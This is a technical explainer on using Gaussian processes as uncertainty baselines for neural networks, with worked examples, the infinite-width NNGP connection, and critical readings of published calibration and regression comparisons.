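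A car's camera system may have time for only one pass per frame, which rules out deep ensembles, dropout and test-time augmentation. DDU can still flag unfamiliar scenes with little extra computation. A new single-pass method should flag them better than DDU does, and should also give better class probabilities than a temperature-scaled network with the same running time. If the new method needs extra computation, the temperature-scaled network can be made larger to match its running time.

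## What is a Gaussian process, and why use one as a standard of comparison?

Most of the baselines so far have been neural networks, so a poor result could come from the network's design, its training or the method that adds uncertainty to it. A Gaussian process (GP) rules out some of these explanations because, in regression, an exact formula gives its mean and variance, with no training run that might stop too early. The textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* notes that geostatisticians call the same method kriging.

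### From a distribution over functions to a prediction

A GP starts with a prior, a probability distribution over functions that describes which functions are plausible before we see any data. *Regression*, the second chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), defines a GP as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. In regression, these variables are the values $f(x)$ of the unknown function at every possible input $x$.

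A mean function, usually zero, and a kernel determine the whole distribution. The kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the function at any single input. The length-scale $\ell$ is roughly how far the input must move before the function can change much.

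Suppose there are $n$ training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and each outcome $y_i$ equals $f(x_i)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. Under the prior, these outcomes and the unknown value $f_*$ at a new input $x_*$ are jointly Gaussian. Conditioning on the observed outcomes gives another Gaussian, with mean and variance

$$\bar f_* = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y},$$

$$\mathbb{V}[f_*] = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

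Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the column of $n$ outcomes, and $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix whose $(i,j)$ entry is $k(x_i,x_j)$. The column $\mathbf{k}_*$ holds the covariances between $f_*$ and the function's values at the training inputs. $I$ is the identity matrix, $\top$ turns a column into a row, and $-1$ denotes the matrix inverse. The mean is a weighted sum of the outcomes, and the variance is the prior variance minus the reduction from observing the data.

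Suppose the only training point is at 0 with an outcome of 2, the kernel has $\sigma_f^2 = 1$ and $\ell = 1$, and the noise variance is 0.01. Then $K+\sigma_n^2 I$ is the number 1.01, so the mean at $x_*$ is $2k/1.01$ and the variance is $1 - k^2/1.01$, where $k = e^{-x_*^2/2}$.

| New input | Kernel value | Mean | Variance of the function | Variance of a new outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
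| 1 | 0.61 | 1.20 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The last column adds the noise variance, because a new measurement will be noisy too. The model's uncertainty is very small close to the training point, and its prediction has returned to the prior three length-scales away.

If the kernel's settings are fixed, the outcome affects only the mean. If it had been 20 instead of 2, the variances would be the same, even though a value of 20 is almost impossible under a prior with variance 1. Outcomes can affect the variances only if they are used to choose the kernel's settings.

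### Choosing the kernel's settings

The signal variance, length-scale and noise variance are the model's hyperparameters, and they strongly affect its uncertainty. In the example, the variance at input 1 is 0.64 with a length-scale of 1, but 0.11 with a length-scale of 3 and 1.00 with a length-scale of 0.3.

One way to choose them is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the prior assigns to the training outcomes:

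$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac12 \mathbf{y}^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} - \tfrac12\log|K+\sigma_n^2 I| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The vertical bars denote a determinant. *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (Rasmussen, 2022) describes the formula as a measure of fit combined with a penalty for complexity. For the single outcome of 2, the log marginal likelihood is −2.90 with a signal variance of 1, −2.11 with 4, and −3.24 with 100. The lowest variance makes an outcome of 2 unlikely, while the highest spreads probability over values far from 2.

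Rasmussen and Williams show the same trade-off for the length-scale. They generated data with the settings of the worked example, then fixed the length-scale at each of two wrong values and optimised the other settings. With a length-scale of 0.3, the fitted noise fell from a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.00005, because rapid changes in the function accounted for the scatter. With a length-scale of 3, it rose to 0.89, because the noise term had to absorb real variation in the function. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the original settings than for either alternative.

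Cross-validation is the alternative to the marginal likelihood, and *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes* (Williams, 2006) covers both. Cross-validation tests predictions directly, so it depends less on the prior being right, but it requires holding back some of the data. Using the same validation data for the GP and the network also makes their tuning easier to compare.

### The case for the baseline

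Exact inference makes failures easier to interpret. If a Bayesian neural network gives poor variances, either its prior is unsuitable or the approximation to its posterior is bad, and finding out which takes a lot of computation. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) needed 44 hours on ten processor cores to sample the posterior of a small network with 100 training points, whereas the GP took seconds. If a GP with exact inference does badly, the fault is in the model's kernel, noise assumption or settings.

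A GP also has few settings to tune. With a squared-exponential kernel it has three, including the noise level, plus one more for each extra input if every input has its own length-scale. Once these are fixed, repeated runs on the same data give the same answer, because there are no random starting weights and no stopping point to choose. The calculation is also fast on small datasets. For the 691 training rows of the Energy dataset, the main step takes about 55 million operations, or a fraction of a second on a laptop.

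The model's behaviour far from the data is also known in advance. With a squared-exponential kernel, the mean returns to zero and the variance to $\sigma_f^2$ whatever the outcomes were, whereas a softmax network's predictions are not guaranteed to return to a known default.

A new method for small regression problems should therefore beat a well-tuned GP to justify its extra complexity. Experimenters already make this comparison in active learning. *Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Neural Networks for Discontinuous and Nonstationary Data* (Ziatdinov, 2024) calls the GP the "gold standard" in that field and uses it as the benchmark for Bayesian networks. Matthews and colleagues recommend that all work on Bayesian neural networks routinely include a GP, for the further reason that wide networks can behave almost exactly like one.

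### Why an infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units and random weights. Its output is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\,\phi(u_j(x)),$$

where $u_j(x)$ is a random weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output weights $v_j$ have mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/H$, and the constant $b$, called a bias, is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_b^2$.

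The $H$ terms in the sum are independent draws from the same distribution. Dividing the weight variance by $H$ keeps the variance of the sum finite, and by the central limit theorem the sum approaches a Gaussian as $H$ grows. By the same theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, so the random function is a GP in the limit. Radford Neal proved this for one hidden layer in the 1990s.

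Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deep networks by making the layers infinitely wide one after another. The resulting kernel, the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, follows from a calculation that goes through the network layer by layer. For inputs with $d$ components,

$$K^0(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}, \qquad K^l(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(z)\,\phi(z')\bigr],$$

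where $x \cdot x'$ is the sum of the products of matching components. The numbers $z$ and $z'$ are Gaussian with mean zero, and their variances and covariance come from $K^{l-1}$. The kernel therefore depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the two variances.

In practice all the layers of a network widen together, which makes the proof harder because the units in a later layer depend on the same random units below them and so are not independent at any finite width. Matthews and colleagues solved this with a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables, whose joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. Their result covers any fixed depth and any continuous nonlinearity that grows no faster than a straight line, including the ReLU.

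For the ReLU, the expectation has an exact formula. With $\sigma_b^2 = 0$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, the correlation between the function's values at two inputs changes from one layer to the next according to

$$c_l = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}, \qquad \theta = \arccos c_{l-1}.$$

Under the ReLU kernel, the correlation between two inputs at right angles rises from 0 to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Lee and colleagues explain that, as depth increases, the kernel approaches a constant and loses the information that distinguishes inputs. A very deep NNGP kernel can therefore be a poor baseline.

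This kernel's error bars can also keep growing with distance from the data, whereas those of the squared-exponential kernel level off. With the same settings, the prior variance at $x$ is $2|x|^2/d$, so doubling every component of the input quadruples the variance. Lee and colleagues removed this effect by rescaling all their images to the same length.

### Separating a network's prior from its training

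The distribution of a network's starting weights acts as a prior over functions. Training then changes the function by gradient descent, usually without computing a posterior. A neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) keeps the prior of the infinitely wide network but replaces training with Bayes' rule, so comparing the trained network with the NNGP can suggest whether poor uncertainty estimates come from the prior or from the training.

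Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, made this comparison on CIFAR-10. The GP was better calibrated than the matching network, and they concluded that training partly causes the network's miscalibration. But the network also differs from the GP in having finite width and in predicting with a single function, while the GP averages over many. Averaging by itself tends to lower confidence. An ensemble of wide networks would be a closer match to the GP.

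Another kernel helps to separate the effects of width and training. If an infinitely wide network is trained by gradient descent in very small steps, its outputs across random initializations still form a GP, which depends on the neural tangent kernel. This GP and the NNGP both assume infinite width but differ in how the network is trained. Adlam and colleagues report that the two followed the same trends, which suggests that gradient descent alone may not explain the poor calibration of finite networks.

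How well the infinite-width limit describes a real network depends on the network's width and depth. Matthews and colleagues passed ten inputs through 2,000 random networks and compared the outputs with 2,000 draws from the corresponding GP. The two distributions became more alike as the networks grew wider, but this happened more slowly in deeper networks. Once both were conditioned on data, networks with three hidden layers of 50 units closely matched the GP on five of six small datasets.

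The limit also removes a finite network's ability to learn features suited to the task, such as the shape of an ear in photographs of cats, because an NNGP's kernel is fixed before any outcomes are observed. Matthews and colleagues therefore suggest that GP behaviour may sometimes be undesirable in a deep network.

### The cost of large datasets

Exact inference stores a matrix of $n^2$ numbers and takes about $n^3/6$ operations, so ten times as much data requires a thousand times as much computation. Lee and colleagues still used exact inference on 50,000 handwritten digits, for which the matrix occupies about 20 gigabytes at eight bytes per number. For the 37 million advertisements in the Criteo dataset, it would occupy 11 petabytes.

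Sparse methods summarise the data with a much smaller set of $M$ inducing points, whose positions the model can learn. Van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, give the computation as proportional to $nM^2$ instead of $n^3$. With 100,000 data points and 1,000 inducing points, this reduces the computation by a factor of 10,000. Training can also use small batches, as it does for networks. But too few inducing points can make the model underfit, so a bad result may again be caused by the approximation.

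Another approach divides the data among several small GPs, called experts, and combines their predictions. *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (Ong, Barucca and colleagues, 2026) explains that a common version overestimates the variance because each expert sees only part of the data. If the worked example had two observations at 0, an exact GP would give a variance of 0.005 there. Two experts with one observation each would both give 0.010, and so would their weighted combination. The paper's correction shrinks the experts' variances, which lowered a calibration error for regression by 12% on average.

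Ovadia and colleagues tried scalable GPs for their 2019 study of dataset shift but found them "challenging to train" on the 37 million advertisements and on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For tasks of that size, researchers can train an exact GP and the network on the same subset of the data. This shows which model learns better from limited data, but not which would be better with all of it.

### Classification needs an approximation

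The exact formulas require Gaussian noise, and class labels don't have it. A GP classifier passes one random function per class through a softmax, so its posterior has no exact formula. Rasmussen and Williams's book covers two approximations, the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation. Adlam and colleagues instead drew samples from the posterior, which was so slow that they used only the simpler kernels.

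A shortcut is to treat classification as regression. For a ten-class problem, Lee and colleagues set the target to 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the others, then predicted the class with the highest mean. This restores exact inference but gives no class probabilities. Adlam and colleagues obtained probabilities by repeatedly sampling an output for each class from its Gaussian and counting how often each class had the highest output. They acknowledge that these confidences are not the Bayesian posterior of any model.

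The shortcut can make certainty about a probability look like certainty about the label. Suppose images of a certain kind show a cat 60% of the time and a dog 40% of the time, and the model has been trained on thousands of them. The variance of each class's function is close to zero, so the cat output is almost always higher and the confidence in "cat" approaches 100%. Adding the noise variance before sampling lowers it to about 60%. A classification study should state how it turned the GP's outputs into probabilities, because a calibration failure may come from that step.

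### Reverting to the prior is not the same as being calibrated

The kernel makes the error bars wide far from the data, but new observations there can still fall outside them. In the worked example, suppose the true function is $2 + 2x$. At input 3 its value is 8, but the GP predicts 0.02 with a standard deviation of 1, so the truth is about eight standard deviations away. The GP is right to be less certain here, but its standard deviation is still far too small. Rising variance on unfamiliar inputs is therefore not evidence of calibration, for a GP or for any method that imitates one.

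An unsuitable kernel also makes a GP too easy to beat. Ziatdinov notes that standard GPs perform poorly on functions that jump or that vary quickly in some places and slowly in others, because they assume a smooth function that behaves similarly everywhere. A material that changes abruptly from one phase to another breaks that assumption. If a network beats a standard GP on such data, it may not beat a GP whose kernel allows for the jump.

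Coarse tuning can also weaken the baseline. For regression on the UCI tables, Adlam and colleagues used a squared-exponential kernel with one length-scale for all inputs. They searched a grid on which neighbouring length-scales differ by a factor of 3.2, and a change of about that size sharply reduced the variance in the worked example. When Rasmussen and Williams modelled a robot arm with 21 inputs, they fitted a separate length-scale to each input by marginal likelihood, so the model could learn to ignore irrelevant inputs. A fair comparison should give the GP at least this much flexibility and try more than one kernel.

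### Combining Gaussian processes with networks

Several hybrids keep a GP's variances but use a network's features. The simplest approach is to train a network $g$, freeze it, and fit a GP to its features, so the kernel becomes $k(g(x),g(x'))$. Adlam and colleagues did this with an NNGP kernel on a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Regression on the features is still exact, and with a linear kernel it amounts to the neural linear model that Ober and Rasmussen tuned. The weakness is that the GP's variance depends only on the features. If the network gives an image unlike the training data the same features as a training image of a cat, the variance will be as low as it is for the cat.

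Deep kernel learning trains the network and the GP together, often by maximising the marginal likelihood. The kernel then has as many parameters as the network, so the model can overfit, a risk for which Ziatdinov cites Ober and colleagues. One way this can happen is through the complexity penalty, $\tfrac12\log|K+\sigma_n^2 I|$. For two training points with the settings of the worked example, the penalty is 0.01 if their function values are uncorrelated and −1.95 if they are perfectly correlated. The network can therefore increase the marginal likelihood by giving points with similar outcomes nearly identical features, which may erase the differences that would identify an unfamiliar input. SNGP counters this loss with spectral normalisation, which keeps the features of very different inputs apart before they reach its approximate GP.

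Deep Gaussian processes stack GPs in layers, using the random outputs of one layer as inputs to the next. The combined function is not a GP, and its posterior has no exact formula. Van der Lende and colleagues describe a training method that gives each layer its own inducing points and passes samples through the hidden layers. In their tests, deep ensembles performed better than deep GPs under distribution shift. A deep GP lacks the exact inference that makes an ordinary GP useful as a baseline, so it needs to be compared with simpler models itself.

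## How do deep networks compare with Gaussian processes in practice?

On small tables of numbers, Gaussian processes (GPs) often match or beat neural networks. On photographs, networks are far more accurate, and much of the GPs' advantage in calibration disappears after a simple correction to the network, such as temperature scaling. The main early evidence comes from a 2020 study by Adlam and colleagues, which tested the GPs that correspond to infinitely wide networks (NNGPs) on image classification, on small regression tables and as the last layer of a pre-trained network.

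### Matched classifiers on CIFAR-10

Adlam and colleagues built one GP classifier from a fully connected network and another from a convolutional network with one or two hidden layers. They tuned the GPs on 5,000 validation images with a budget of 250 trials. They then reused each GP's settings, such as depth and the variance of the starting weights, in the matching finite network, and tuned only its width, learning rate and training time. In a supplement, they also tuned all the network's settings from scratch. The table gives results on ordinary test images, except for the last column, which gives ECE on images with the heaviest artificial fog. The NLL is averaged per image, and the Brier score is summed over classes.

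| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL | ECE, heavy fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, GP's settings | 48.7% | 0.209 | 0.711 | 1.74 | 0.279 |
| Fully connected network, all settings tuned | 47.8% | 0.217 | 0.721 | 1.80 | 0.282 |
| Fully connected GP | 51.8% | 0.072 | 0.629 | 1.40 | 0.057 |
| Convolutional network, GP's settings | 57.6% | 0.283 | 0.685 | 2.18 | 0.420 |
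| Convolutional network, all settings tuned | 63.2% | 0.265 | 0.605 | 2.12 | 0.472 |
| Convolutional GP | 60.9% | 0.031 | 0.519 | 1.12 | 0.134 |

Each GP beat the network that shared its settings on every measure. But those settings suited the GP, and the convolutional network became more accurate than the GP once it was tuned separately, including at all five levels of fog. Tuning hardly improved the network's calibration, so unequal tuning explains the GP's original advantage in accuracy but not in ECE. The search for settings was also unreliable, since the fully connected network did slightly worse with everything tuned than with the GP's settings.

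A more serious gap is that neither network received temperature scaling. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has an NLL of 2.30, so the convolutional networks, at 2.18 and 2.12, scored little better than a uniform guess despite being right about 60% of the time. Suppose someone replaced every confidence of the fully tuned network with its overall accuracy, 0.632, and divided the rest equally among the other nine classes. Its NLL would be

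$$-\left(0.632\ln 0.632 + 0.368\ln\frac{0.368}{9}\right) = 1.47.$$

This correction treats every image the same, yet it would close about 65% of the gap between the network and the GP. Temperature scaling on the validation images would probably close more of it.

Adlam and colleagues also tested both convolutional models on images of house numbers and of the unfamiliar objects in CIFAR-100. Mean confidence on the house numbers was 0.46 for the GP and 0.72 for the network, but the network was more confident in general. The ECE and accuracy imply that mean confidence on familiar images was at most 0.86 for the network and between 0.58 and 0.64 for the GP. Confidence therefore fell by about the same amount on the house numbers, by at most 0.14 for the network and by 0.12 to 0.18 for the GP. On CIFAR-100 it fell more for the GP, by at least 0.10, compared with at most 0.05 for the network.

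### Corrupted photographs

Adlam and colleagues treated the class labels as regression targets, which let them use exact inference and run the full 2019 test of Ovadia and colleagues, with its 80 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. Each row below gives the quartiles of ECE over those versions, and the last two rows repeat the 2019 results.

| Model | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
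|---|---|---|---|
| GP, convolutional kernel | 0.022 | 0.046 | 0.071 |
| GP, squared-exponential kernel | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.069 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |

The GPs have an advantage on the most damaging corruptions, as the study claims, but the ensemble and dropout both have a lower ECE at the median.

The GP's predictions were also much less useful. Its accuracy was 68.3% at the upper quartile, while a single WideResNet in the same study's supplement had 72.6% at the lower quartile, so the network did better on hard corruptions than the GP did on easy ones. The network's median Brier score was 0.247 and the GP's was 0.464. Adlam and colleagues acknowledge that even the best kernels of this type perform well below the best networks.

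The choice of kernel mattered more than whether it was derived from a neural network. The fully connected NNGP kernel had a median Brier score of 0.586, slightly worse than the 0.580 of the standard squared-exponential kernel. Only the convolutional kernel, which uses the positions of pixels, did clearly better, at 0.464.

### Small regression tables

For regression, Adlam and colleagues used the eight smallest of the ten UCI datasets. They used a validation set to tune two GPs, one with an NNGP kernel and one with a squared-exponential kernel, and copied the results for the neural methods from earlier papers. Those results include the tuned dropout runs of Mukhoti and colleagues, but the deep ensembles had trained for only 40 epochs. Each cell gives the root mean squared error, then the NLL.

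| Dataset | Tuned dropout | PBP-MV | GP, squared-exponential | GP, NNGP kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.90 / 2.40 | 3.11 / 2.54 | 3.24 / 2.63 | 3.07 / 2.65 |
| Concrete | 4.82 / 2.93 | 5.08 / 3.04 | 5.63 / 3.52 | 5.25 / 3.19 |
| Energy | 0.54 / 1.21 | 0.45 / 1.01 | 0.50 / 0.78 | 0.57 / 1.01 |
| Kin8nm | 0.08 / −1.14 | 0.07 / −1.28 | 0.07 / −1.11 | 0.07 / −1.15 |
| Naval | 0.00 / −4.45 | 0.00 / −4.85 | 0.00 / −10.07 | 0.00 / −10.01 |
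| Power | 4.01 / 2.80 | 3.91 / 2.78 | 3.82 / 2.94 | 3.61 / 2.77 |
| Wine | 0.62 / 0.93 | 0.64 / 0.97 | 0.64 / −0.78 | 0.57 / −0.98 |
| Yacht | 0.67 / 1.25 | 0.81 / 1.64 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.41 / 1.07 |

Adlam and colleagues report that the NNGP had the lowest error on five of the eight datasets: outright on Power, Wine and Yacht, and tied after rounding on the other two. On negative log-likelihood (NLL), one of the two GPs was clearly best on Energy, Naval and Yacht, where the inputs determine the outcome almost exactly. Dropout had the best NLL on Boston and Concrete, and PBP-MV had the best on Kin8nm.

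Models with lower error did not always have better variances. On Yacht, the NNGP had a lower error than the squared-exponential GP but a much worse NLL. On Naval, the squared-exponential GP's NLL corresponds to a constant standard deviation of about 0.00001, and dropout's to about 0.003. All the errors on Naval round to zero in the table, so we can't tell whether the GP's advantage comes from its means or its variances.

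### The Wine result

The NLL on Wine is surprisingly low for both GPs. If a model gives every prediction the same variance $\sigma^2$ and has a root mean squared error of $r$, its average NLL satisfies

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\log(2\pi e)+\log r\;\approx\;1.42+\log r,$$

with equality when $\sigma = r$. For the NNGP's error of 0.57, the minimum is 0.86, which is 1.84 above the reported −0.98. For the squared-exponential GP, the minimum is 0.97 and the reported value is −0.78. The neural methods all score between 0.93 and 0.97, very close to what a constant variance would give.

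A model can score below this minimum if it predicts larger variances where its errors are larger. On Energy, for example, the ensemble has an NLL of 1.38, while the minimum for its error is 2.16. Apart from Naval, where rounding obscures the errors, no entry in the study is more than 0.8 below its minimum.

Repeated rows are one possible cause. The red-wine table contains some, so a random split can put an exact copy of a test wine in the training set. The outcomes are whole-number ratings, which a GP with very little noise can reproduce exactly for these copies. If this happened for a quarter of the test wines, with a predicted standard deviation of 0.0004, and the rest had a constant variance that matched their errors, the average NLL would be −0.98 and the overall error could still be 0.57. Such copies would also help explain the NNGP's unusually low error, but the squared-exponential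 GP has an equally odd likelihood with an ordinary error of 0.64.

A sign error is another possibility. One version of the table gives dropout an NLL of −2.40 on Boston, where the correct value is 2.40. The NNGP's −0.98 would be unremarkable if it were 0.98, but the other GP's NLL would still be too low at 0.78 unless its variances differed between wines. The published numbers are not enough to identify the cause, so the Wine result should not be counted in favor of either GP until someone reruns the experiment.

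### A Gaussian process as the last layer

The third experiment avoids the GP's weakness on images by using a network to extract the features. Adlam and colleagues kept the weights of EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet, fixed and fitted either a small three-layer network or an NNGP to its features for CIFAR-10. They also tried fine-tuning, which adjusts all of EfficientNet's weights. The table gives medians over the corrupted test sets, except for the upper quartile of ECE.

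| Method | Accuracy | Brier score | NLL | ECE | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 80.2% | 0.351 | 1.517 | 0.160 | 0.247 |
| Small network, temperature scaling | 80.2% | 0.281 | 0.612 | 0.030 | 0.092 |
| Ensemble of small networks | 81.2% | 0.331 | 1.411 | 0.154 | 0.243 |
| Ensemble, dropout and temperature scaling | 81.3% | 0.265 | 0.569 | 0.028 | 0.079 |
| GP last layer | 81.3% | 0.271 | 0.586 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
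| Whole network fine-tuned | 89.4% | 0.155 | 0.320 | 0.015 | 0.051 |
| Whole network fine-tuned, GP last layer | 89.6% | 0.153 | 0.374 | 0.022 | 0.046 |

The GP cut the median ECE from 0.160 to 0.025, while the ensemble barely changed it. This is a weak test of ensembles because all the members shared the same features, as in the 2026 study of satellite images. Temperature scaling alone lowered the median ECE to 0.030, which is about 96% of the GP's reduction. The study reports this result only in the supplement, not in its main table.

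The strongest fixed-feature baseline combines an ensemble, dropout and temperature scaling. The GP scores better than this baseline in six of nine comparisons, one at each quartile of the Brier score, NLL and ECE. The baseline scores better in the other three, which include the median Brier score and median NLL. The GP's clearest advantage is under strong corruption, where its upper-quartile ECE is 0.044, compared with 0.079 for the baseline.

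Fine-tuning the whole network helped far more than either approach and left little reason to use the GP. The fine-tuned network with its ordinary softmax had a lower NLL than the version with a GP last layer at all three quartiles, and a lower ECE at all but the upper quartile.

A separate test on the WideResNet compared a GP last layer with a deep ensemble of five separately trained networks. The ensemble had a better Brier score, NLL and accuracy at every quartile, with a median NLL of 0.483 compared with 0.570 for the GP. The GP had a lower median ECE, 0.017 compared with 0.066, so which method looks better depends on the metric. Temperature scaling, which was not applied to the ensemble, might have easily removed some of its ECE, but the ensemble also required training five networks instead of one.

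Adlam and colleagues also claim that the GP last layer needs only 1,000 training images to match ensembles. Its median ECE was 0.062, lower than the ensemble's, but its accuracy was 75.8%, more than five points below the ensemble's. The networks were trained on the full dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how well a network would do with 1,000 images.

A GP can also correct the confidence of a trained network. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, note that researchers had not systematically compared earlier GP corrections with standard calibration methods. In Lee and Kim's preliminary test on radar images, temperature scaling was the most consistent standard method whether the classifier was trained on 10% or 100% of the data. A GP correction therefore needs to improve on temperature scaling to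 justify its extra computation.

### Far from the training data

Arguments for Gaussian processes (GPs) often concern inputs unlike the training data. In *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on two clusters of points in a plane, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). The GP's predictions were uncertain everywhere far from the clusters, while those of Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian neural network were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes. The Bayesian network used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so a poor approximation to the posterior is unlikely to explain its confidence.

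They found the same pattern with handwritten digits. After training models on zeros and ones, they combined an image $x^0$ of a zero with an image $x^1$ of a one to make $t\,x^1 + (1-t)\,x^0$. Values of $t$ between 0 and 1 blend the two images, and all the models were uncertain near the middle. Values below 0 or above 1 exaggerate the difference between the images, and only the GP was uncertain there.

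These tests suit a GP, whose kernel measures distance from the training data directly. Liu and colleagues proved that a GP classifier is uncertain about any input with low kernel similarity to all the training points, but they note that it will miss unfamiliar inputs if its kernel overestimates similarity. Dropout did detect the digits 2 to 9, which are more realistic unfamiliar inputs than exaggerated mixtures. In their experiment with photographs, a dropout network was confident about many CIFAR-100 images, but that experiment did not include a GP.

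High uncertainty far from the data isn't always more accurate. If the two clusters in the plane have the same round shape, a point at (20, 20) almost certainly belongs to the class of the nearer cluster, so the network's high confidence is correct.

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, could check this because they generated their data from known distributions. They compared four neural-network methods, including an ensemble and dropout, with a GP classifier and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates the density of each class. Every data point had a random direction and a distance $r$ from the centre, and one class tended to lie further out. For one of their datasets, the odds in favour of the outer class are

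$$\frac{P(\text{outer}\mid r)}{P(\text{inner}\mid r)} = \tfrac18\, e^{r/4}.$$

At $r = 20$, where training points become rare, the outer class has a probability of about 95%. At $r = 80$, the odds are about 60 million to one.

All six methods were fairly well calibrated where training data were plentiful. In the sparse outer region of this dataset, the networks matched the true probabilities almost perfectly, but the GP's probabilities were too close to 0.5. Much further out, the GP stayed near 0.5 with high uncertainty, while most of the networks gave probabilities near 1 with almost no uncertainty. Grefsrud and colleagues explain that a ReLU network becomes a linear function far from its training data, so its softmax output approaches 0 or 1. On their other main dataset, the networks' probabilities in the outer region were first too low and then too high.

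Which behaviour is better depends on the purpose. A network can extend a trend correctly, but its confidence gives no warning that the data don't support the extension. A physicist looking for anomalous events would want that warning. Someone who expects the trend to continue would get better predictions from the network.

A GP's uncertainty can also be too low far from the training data. When Grefsrud and colleagues gave both classes the same distribution, the GP correctly predicted a probability of 0.5, but its uncertainty about that probability fell almost to zero everywhere, including far from the data. Because the classes did not differ, the fitted signal variance shrank towards zero, and this one parameter sets the uncertainty for all inputs. A milder form of this effect appeared on the main datasets, where adding training data lowered the GP's uncertainty even in distant regions with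 no data. Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalising from three artificial datasets with two inputs each.

### Choosing the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation uses uncertainty estimates to find the input that gives the best result, such as the recipe for the most absorbent material, when each trial is expensive. A model called a surrogate predicts the result of every possible trial and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm then chooses a trial that looks promising or informative, adds the result to the data and repeats the process.

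Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, compared standard GPs with several kinds of neural network as surrogates on artificial functions and six real-world problems, repeating each experiment ten times. No surrogate was consistently best. GPs found the best solutions for planning mobile-phone coverage and landing a simulated spacecraft, while Bayesian neural networks did much better on a pest-control problem. Among the finite-width networks with a distribution over all their weights, those that used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generally did best.

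Deep ensembles did poorly, although their results on images are strong. Li and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the small number of data points, and the ensembles improved greatly when the algorithm could run more trials.

On problems with many input variables, standard GPs usually found worse solutions than the networks. Infinitely wide networks did best, and these are themselves GPs with a kernel derived from a network. The poor results in high dimensions therefore come from the standard kernels rather than from GPs in general. Those kernels depend only on the distance between two inputs, which becomes less informative as the number of variables grows. Infinitely wide networks can't learn features from the data, but they did better than finite networks that can, probably because there was too little data to learn features from.

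A surrogate can succeed because of good predictions or good uncertainty estimates, so Li and colleagues built hybrids that took the mean from one model and the uncertainty from another. Infinite-width networks and networks fitted with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo often had better means, but standard GPs had better uncertainty estimates. This is more direct evidence for the quality of GP uncertainty estimates than the overall rankings are. But it only concerns how useful the estimates are for choosing trials, and a model can choose well even if its intervals have the wrong coverage.

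Li and colleagues also point out that researchers designed the standard test problems with GP surrogates in mind, which may favour GPs. However, the networks have more design choices, and a search over architectures improved them considerably on some problems. Few users could run such a search when each trial takes a lot of time or money.

### Deep Gaussian processes against ensembles

Van der Lende and colleagues compared deep GPs with deep ensembles on two larger tables, tuning each method with 20 trials. One table has 45,730 protein structures with nine inputs each. The other has 11,500 brain recordings, some taken during epileptic seizures, with 178 inputs each. They also tested a deep GP variant called the deep sigma point process, which replaces the random samples in the hidden layers with a few learned points and is trained to maximise the likelihood of the outcomes directly.

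| Model | Protein: mean absolute error | Protein: NLL | Protein: calibration error | Seizures: accuracy | Seizures: NLL | Seizures: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep GP | 3.43 | 3.41 | 0.132 | 91.2% | 0.258 | 0.054 |
| Deep sigma point process | 4.02 | 2.99 | 0.026 | 96.9% | 0.091 | 0.035 |
| Deep ensemble | 5.53 | 3.39 | 0.112 | 97.6% | 0.073 | 0.040 |

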